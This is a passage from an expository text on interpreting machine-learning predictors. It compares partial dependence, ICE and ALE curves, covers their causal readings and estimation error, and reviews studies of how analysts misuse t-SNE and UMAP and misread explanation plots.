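The partial dependence curve rises by 43,750 in every interval, because it always averages over all six houses. To find its height at 50 square metres, we have to price a five-room house of that size. The ALE calculation never makes the five-room house smaller than 100 square metres.

ALE also needs only two runs of *f* per row, regardless of the number of intervals. A partial dependence plot with 50 values on the horizontal axis needs 25 times as many.

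Apley and Zhu tested ALE and partial dependence plots on 200 points scattered closely around a diagonal line, with an outcome of *x*₁ + *x*₂² plus noise. They fitted 50 neural networks, each to a new sample, and the networks' accuracy in cross-validation was close to the best possible. The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola every time. Many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful, so a predictor can test well even when its partial dependence plot misrepresents the process that generated the data.

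The methods also gave different results for a neural network that predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington. In the ALE plot, predicted rentals rose with the "feels-like" temperature up to about 26°C and then fell, while in the partial dependence plot they kept rising even above 40°C. The partial dependence plot includes predictions for winter hours with an actual temperature near freezing and a "feels-like" temperature of 40°C. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE plot because it agrees with common sense. That is a good reason to trust it about how cyclists behave, but both plots are correct calculations from the same network.

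ALE lacks the individual curves that make ICE useful. In the simulation where half the slopes for *X*₂ are 5 and half are −5, the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence plot, because each interval contains both kinds of case. The GADGET algorithm avoids this by grouping the local changes before averaging them. For a feature with unordered categories, such as a house's style, the analyst also has to choose an order, because ALE relies on small changes in the feature's value.

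Each step of an ALE curve describes different houses, and the data support only the individual steps. Apley and Zhu therefore warn against reading the whole curve as what would happen to one house if its size went from the smallest value to the largest with everything else fixed.

### Grömping's defence of partial dependence

The usual advice, repeated in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), is to use partial dependence and ICE for independent features and ALE for correlated ones. Grömping disagrees. She argues that ALE plots are defective because an ALE curve mixes a feature's own effect with its interactions, in a way that depends on the correlations in the data.

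She demonstrates this with a rule simple enough to solve exactly:

$$
f(x_1, x_2) = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2
$$

The features are normal, with means of 10 and 50 and standard deviations of 2 and 5. The partial dependence on *x*₂ is a straight line with a slope of 0.5, whatever the correlation. The slope of the ALE curve, worked out from her formulas, changes with the correlation:

| Correlation | ALE slope at x₂ = 40 | At x₂ = 50 | At x₂ = 60 |
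|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The predictor is the same in every row, and all its ICE curves are straight lines. The ALE curve bends because cases with different values of *x*₂ also tend to have different values of *x*₁, which sets the slope of each line. The same thing happened with the six houses, where larger houses had more rooms. Grömping compares this to the fault that led Friedman to reject averages over real cases.

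Apley and Zhu had noticed this property and consider the dispute largely academic, because nobody should interpret a single-feature curve alone when interactions are strong. They also consider the bend somewhat reasonable. If *f* is *x*₁*x*₂ and the features are positively correlated, raising *x*₁ slightly tends to raise the prediction for real cases with a positive *x*₁ and lower it for those with a negative *x*₁. The ALE curve is a parabola that shows this, while the partial dependence curve is flat.

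Partial dependence and ALE curves each correctly describe something different. Partial dependence averages predictions over all pairings of a size with the other features of a house, while ALE describes how predictions change when the sizes of existing houses change slightly. The choice between them matters less if the analyst draws marked ICE curves, because the slope of an ALE curve at any value is roughly the average slope of the ICE curves marked there.

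Grömping concedes that her argument assumes a predictor that is right everywhere. She also fitted two random forests to 2,000 points from the rule with a correlation of −0.9. Both explained 95.3% of the variation in the training data. Their typical errors were 18 and 12 over a grid that included the empty corners, compared with 0.2 for a correctly specified regression. In the worse forest, most ICE curves rose near their own marks and fell elsewhere. The partial dependence plot averaged mostly falling stretches and was almost flat, while the ALE curve rose in the middle at about the right rate.

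Her remedy is to split the cases by a feature correlated with the plotted one, average the ICE curves within each group, and draw each average only over the values that occur in that group. For the cars, predicted fuel economy fell steeply with engine displacement among the least powerful fifth and hardly at all among the most powerful. The method works well when one feature can represent a whole group of correlated features. It would not help much against a hundred weak correlations, since splitting on any one feature would leave the plotted feature nearly as constrained as before.

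### Errors in estimating the curves

Even without extrapolation, a curve drawn from a limited sample is only an estimate. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, separated the error into parts due to the predictor and parts due to the rows used for drawing the plot. For partial dependence, the variance due to the choice of rows is:

$$
\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}\left[f(v, X_C)\right]
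$$

This is the variance of the heights of the ICE curves at *v*, divided by the number of rows. If the heights have a standard deviation of 50,000, a plot from 100 rows is typically off by 5,000 and one from 10,000 rows by 500. Much of this error only moves the whole curve up or down, and centring the curve removes that part if the feature has no interactions.

In their simulations, ALE was particularly sensitive to the number of rows. Each step uses only the rows in one interval, so splitting 100 rows into 50 intervals leaves two per step. Wider intervals contain more rows but blur the curve's shape and require larger changes to each row.

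Heiß and colleagues also compared drawing the curves from training data with drawing them from held-back data, a choice on which analysts disagree. Held-back data is cleaner in theory, but the bias from using training data was negligible, and having more rows mattered more than avoiding it. For predictors that overfit, averaging curves over several cross-validation refits reduced the error further. Each method was measured against its own ideal curve, so these comparisons don't show whether partial dependence or ALE is the better thing to estimate.

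### Taking the predictor at face value

Another defence of ICE curves accepts that they extrapolate. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) describe several ways to define a feature's importance. One is to take the fitted function "at its face value" and look at what changes its output. On this view, a prediction for an unusual case is as much a fact about *f* as any other prediction. Chen and colleagues take the same position on refused loans.

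The argument is strong when someone might submit the unusual case. Predictors get used on people who differ from everyone in the training data, and Grömping stresses that a flexible predictor can't be expected to treat them appropriately. A curve that extrapolates can reveal inappropriate predictions before they harm anyone. Her two forests were equally accurate on the training data, and a user could have learned which to avoid only from how they behaved away from it. Goldstein and colleagues suggest drawing ICE curves from random points to explore parts of the feature space that the data don't cover.

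The argument is weak for cases that cannot occur. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling pregnancy status in data on both sexes produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women. Predictions for pregnant men aren't useful, and including them in the average makes a partial dependence plot less accurate about the predictor's behavior on real patients. An auditor therefore has to distinguish rare cases from impossible ones, which requires knowledge of the subject because the correlations don't show the difference.

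### When a curve shows cause and effect

Partial dependence has one more defence, which comes from the study of causation. Zhao and Hastie noticed that Friedman's formula is identical to the *back-door adjustment* that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from data without an experiment:

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(X_j = v)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid X_j = v,\, X_C\right]\,\right]
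$$

The left-hand side is the average outcome if someone set the feature to *v*, as opposed to merely finding it there. If *f* is a good estimate of the inner average on the right, the right-hand side is the partial dependence function. The formula is valid if the other features *C* meet the *back-door condition*, which has two parts:

- No feature in *C* is an effect of the feature being changed.
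- The features in *C* block every back-door path, meaning every chain of causal links that connects the feature to the outcome and begins with an arrow into the feature.

Suppose we want the effect of renovation on price. If the table includes an energy rating that renovation improves, the first part of the back-door criterion fails, because holding the rating fixed removes some of the benefit. If owners in rich neighbourhoods renovate more and their houses would sell for more anyway, neighbourhood wealth creates a back-door path. Including wealth as a feature blocks that path. But adding a feature and holding it fixed can also open a path that was closed, if the feature is a common effect of two causes.

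The first part implies that a feature's curve can't show its total effect on the outcome if that feature affects another one in the table. So the curves for hundreds of related features can't all show causal effects, even if the predictor is perfect.

In the Boston data, Zhao and Hastie assumed that air pollution doesn't affect the other features, which include crime, distance to the city and the number of rooms. Predicted home values hardly changed with pollution until it reached a certain level, and then dropped sharply. The ICE curves were similar for all tracts, so the drop didn't seem to depend on the other features. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from something not recorded in the data.

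ICE curves can still be informative when the feature of interest affects other features. In the raw data, homes further from Boston's employment centres were worth more. Distance probably affects other features such as crime, so its partial dependence plot doesn't show its total effect. The ICE curves hold those features fixed, so they show the direct effect, provided there are no other hidden causes. Unlike the raw data, they showed higher predicted values for homes closer to the centres, although the difference was substantial only at very short distances.

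The causal reading still requires data. The adjustment formula uses the average outcome for every combination of *v* and the other features, and where a combination never occurs, the prediction from *f* is a guess. This was hardly a problem in the depression trial, where both treatments were realistic options. But the distance curves include predictions of what a crowded city tract would be worth if it were far from the city but otherwise unchanged, and few tracts in the data resemble that.

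## Do readers draw the right conclusions from these plots?

Some errors come from the plots, as when t-SNE draws wide gaps around a faint grouping. Others come from readers, who may misunderstand an axis or rely on distances that the plot doesn't preserve. Training can help readers avoid the second kind of error, but it can't change what a plot leaves out.

### Misuse of t-SNE and UMAP

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, looked for misuse among researchers who design interactive graphics for exploring data and should know these methods well. They searched the main visualization journals and conferences from 2008, when t-SNE appeared. Of the 312 papers they found, they kept 136 that used dimensionality reduction to display data.

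The researchers defined misuse as using a method for a task that depends on structure the method doesn't aim to preserve. Drawing on earlier benchmarks and user studies, they judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. They judged PCA and multidimensional scaling suitable for comparing distances between points, distances between clusters, cluster density and the separation of labelled classes.

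t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. Most papers that wanted to find neighbours, clusters or outliers chose a suitable method, but far fewer did so for the other four tasks. UMAP had the highest ratio of misuse to use, although researchers also misused PCA and multidimensional scaling about half the time. In 44% of the papers, they gave no reason for their choice. The pattern was similar in papers published after 2016 and after 2019, when influential guides to t-SNE and UMAP came out.

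These figures count unsuitable choices of method, not wrong conclusions. A researcher who compares cluster distances on a t-SNE map may still be right about them. The suitability ratings are also debatable. Jeon and colleagues count looking for outliers on a t-SNE map as correct use, although Bergam and colleagues showed that t-SNE can hide outliers among ordinary points. The rating relies partly on *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021), an experiment in which participants circled the cluster, if any, that contained a highlighted point. That is much easier than finding an outlier that isn't highlighted, such as a fraudulent user.

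The results may not carry over to other fields either. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reviewed work in biology, chemistry, physics and business, where researchers used linear methods such as PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. It also found uses of dimensionality reduction that could lead to false interpretations.

### Why analysts choose the wrong map

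Jeon and colleagues then interviewed 12 people who regularly use these methods, half from visual analytics and half from other fields, such as chemistry and bioinformatics. Four knew only t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of those four could hardly tell the three apart. Five said that fellow researchers recommended t-SNE and UMAP, and two of these followed such advice without question. Two had asked ChatGPT which method to use. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise anything less familiar.

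Eight of the 12 had adjusted the settings by hand to get an attractive or easily interpreted map with well-separated groups. Four had done so without understanding what the settings did. t-SNE and UMAP tend to exaggerate gaps between clusters, so an analyst who keeps the map with the clearest gaps may be selecting the most exaggerated one.

Experience seems to make people's judgements of maps more consistent. *DumbleDR* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people chose two good maps and a bad one from a set of nine. Their preferences varied widely, but experts agreed with one another more than novices did. The experts weren't necessarily right, since they had little information about the original data and may just have had similar tastes.

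Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight specialists in dimensionality reduction. Five blamed software, because good packages are easy to find for t-SNE and UMAP but not for the alternatives. Two suspected that people naturally prefer clearly separated clusters. Others said the survey papers meant to help are too hard for beginners. All eight agreed that misuse persists, but Jeon and colleagues had recruited them from among people who had written papers about it.

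### Should software choose the map?

Since written warnings have had little visible effect, Jeon and colleagues propose automating part of the work. Software would handle repetitive steps such as tuning the settings, and the analyst would make the final choice of method. They imagine an assistant that estimates how much the user knows and warns them when a setting looks unsuitable. They have not tested such a system.

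Jeon and colleagues take seriously the objection that automation takes judgement away from the analyst. People who always receive a finished map have little reason to learn how it works, so they may not notice when it is bad. They may also stop comparing maps, even though comparison often reveals that a pattern depends on the method.

The objection is strongest against software that makes every decision. Users who choose a perplexity by trial and error exercise little judgement worth preserving, particularly if they don't know what perplexity means. But they do need judgement to decide whether their question is about neighbours or distances between clusters, and software can't infer that from the data. If users had to state their task first, and the program then recommended PCA to those who wanted to compare distances between clusters, it would prevent a common mistake and might teach them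 something.

### How people read curves

Curve plots look easier to read than maps because their axes have definite meanings, but many readers don't know those meanings. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a predictor of whether someone earned over $50,000 and a tool for explaining it. The tool showed either the curves of an additive predictor or SHAP plots of a boosted one. The researchers had planted problems in the data, such as replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so that predicted income spiked at 38.

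Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike at 38, and participants noticed 2.5 of six problems on average. But they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The curve had correctly shown something odd about the predictor, but this participant accepted it as reasonable.

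Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. When asked what the vertical axis of a single-feature plot represented, 1.9% answered accurately, 7.5% answered partly accurately, and 43% repeated the axis title. The rest were wrong. The question was demanding, since someone can see that a curve peaks at 38 without being able to define the vertical axis. But many of those who were wrong thought the axis showed the prediction itself or the recorded outcome, which could lead to real mistakes.

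The researchers rearranged the feature names on some of the charts shown to about half of the participants, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the predictor than the others, but they were no more likely to express suspicions about it and rated it about as ready for use. People with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the predictor. That suggests training could help, though experienced people may differ from beginners in other ways. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted such tools.

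None of those plots was an ICE plot. The largest experiment with individual curves is by Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, who surveyed 818 people, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning. In the main comparison, 438 participants each saw one of six kinds of explanation for seven loan decisions, made by a predictor with five features. They had to say whether the predictor would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision each way. These were the average scores:

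| Explanation | Comprehension score |
|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 |
| ELI5 table of contributions | 36.3 |
| Ceteris paribus curves | 23.9 |
| Anchors, which are if-then rules | 23.0 |

Ceteris paribus curves are single ICE curves, shown here with one panel per feature. Participants had to judge each feature's importance from how much its curve rose or fell, whereas a bar chart shows importance directly. Making importance explicit improved comprehension in a follow-up experiment, so at least part of the difficulty came from the plot's design.

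The questions also favoured bar charts, because Kaufman and colleagues didn't ask what would happen if an applicant worked ten more hours a week, which a curve shows and a bar chart doesn't. They found that people who understood the predictor better trusted it less, because they noticed that it favoured men. So a plot that makes users more comfortable with a predictor isn't necessarily helping them understand it.

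There is little evidence on how well readers understand full ICE plots. In *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight business-process specialists about three kinds of plot, including one based on ICE. That plot showed the average recorded outcome for each value of a feature, along with the number of cases, but no individual curves. The four specialists without machine-learning experience found it too complex, and its two vertical axes confused some of them.

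*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* offers a closer comparison. It tested plots that show several curves for one feature, each for a different condition on the other features. After standard instructions, 25 participants answered five warm-up questions, and 83.2% of their answers were correct. The warm-up used a simple artificial predictor, but the result suggests that people can read a few labelled curves if someone explains them first.

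None of these experiments tested whether people can detect an interaction from crossing ICE curves, which is the plot's main purpose. There is also little evidence on how well people combine plots. In 2019, *How Much Can We See?* reported finding no literature on how far people can combine more than two partial dependence plots to understand a predictor. They would have to combine many more for a predictor with hundreds of features.

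### The line-up test

Even a careful reader can't tell by eye whether ICE curves cross because the real process has an interaction or because a flexible predictor has fitted noise. Goldstein and colleagues designed a test for this, adapting an idea from earlier work on statistical graphics. It works like a police line-up, with the real plot hidden among plots made from data in which the chosen feature has no interactions. For feature *j*, the artificial outcomes come from:

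$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat{y}_i &= g(x_{ij}) + h(x_{i,-j}), \qquad r_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i \\
y_i^{*} &= \hat{y}_i + r_i^{*}
\end{aligned}
$$

The steps are:

1. Fit a model that adds a function *g* of the chosen feature to a function *h* of all the others. The other features may interact with one another inside *h*.
2. Compute each case's residual *r*, the gap between its recorded outcome and this model's prediction.
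3. Resample the residuals, or keep their sizes and shuffle their signs, and add them back to the predictions. If the model predicts a depression score of 12 for a patient who scored 15, shuffling the signs gives that patient an artificial score of 15 or 9.
4. Fit the original type of predictor to the artificial outcomes and draw its ICE plot. Any interaction with the chosen feature in this plot is spurious.
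5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 19 such plots, and put the real one among them at random.
6. Ask someone to pick the plot that looks different.

If the feature has no real interactions, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice counts as significant at the 5% level. The viewer must not have seen the real plot before, which rules out the analyst who made it. The result also depends on how well *g* and *h* fit the data.

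For the treatment variable in the depression trial, the real plot was easy to identify, and Goldstein and colleagues thought it would have stood out among more than 20. The wine data gave a less certain result. Two of the 20 plots for pH looked more extreme than most of the others, and only one of them was real, so a viewer could have picked the wrong one. Goldstein and colleagues call this modest evidence of an interaction. Showing only the original ICE plots could have made the two findings look equally secure.

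### A line-up for a thousand features

The test takes 19 refits per feature, and features can't share them because each set of artificial data removes the interactions of a different feature. A predictor with 1,000 features would need 19,000 refits and 20,000 plots. Looking at each plot for ten seconds would take about 56 hours. If none of the features interacted, viewers would still pick the real plot by chance for about 50 of them.

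A standard correction for multiple tests divides the 5% level by the number of features. With 1,000 features, each real plot would have to stand out among 20,000, and looking at all 20 million plots would take over six years. More viewers could share the work, but nobody can compare 20,000 plots at once.

The test is more practical after an algorithm has narrowed the list. An analyst could rank the features on half of the data and run line-ups for the top ten on the other half, which would take 190 refits and 200 plots. Separate halves matter because features rank highly when their curves cross a lot, even if only by chance, and those features would stand out in a line-up made from the same data. Even with separate halves, ten tests at the 5% level have up to a 40% chance of at least one false finding if they are independent and no interaction is real.

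PINT, the permutation test that Herbinger and colleagues developed, is better suited to the first stage because each refit can be used to test every feature, and the test compares numbers instead of pictures. The line-up can then check whether the pattern a person sees in the final plot could be noise.

### What a perfect reader still couldn't know

Training could stop analysts from measuring distances between t-SNE clusters, tuning a map until its clusters separate, or accepting a spike at age 38 without checking the data. People still misuse maps after years of published advice, so warnings inside the software may work better than more articles. Explicit labels on curve plots would also help untrained readers.

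Other problems would remain even for a reader who understood the methods perfectly. Such a reader couldn't tell from a t-SNE map how strongly the data are clustered, or from an ICE curve whether a prediction is right where there are no data. They also couldn't detect a product of three balanced features from partial dependence plots of one or two of them, because those plots are all flat.

In such cases, a perfect reader would draw no conclusions from the plot and would instead go back to the original features, collect new data or run another test.
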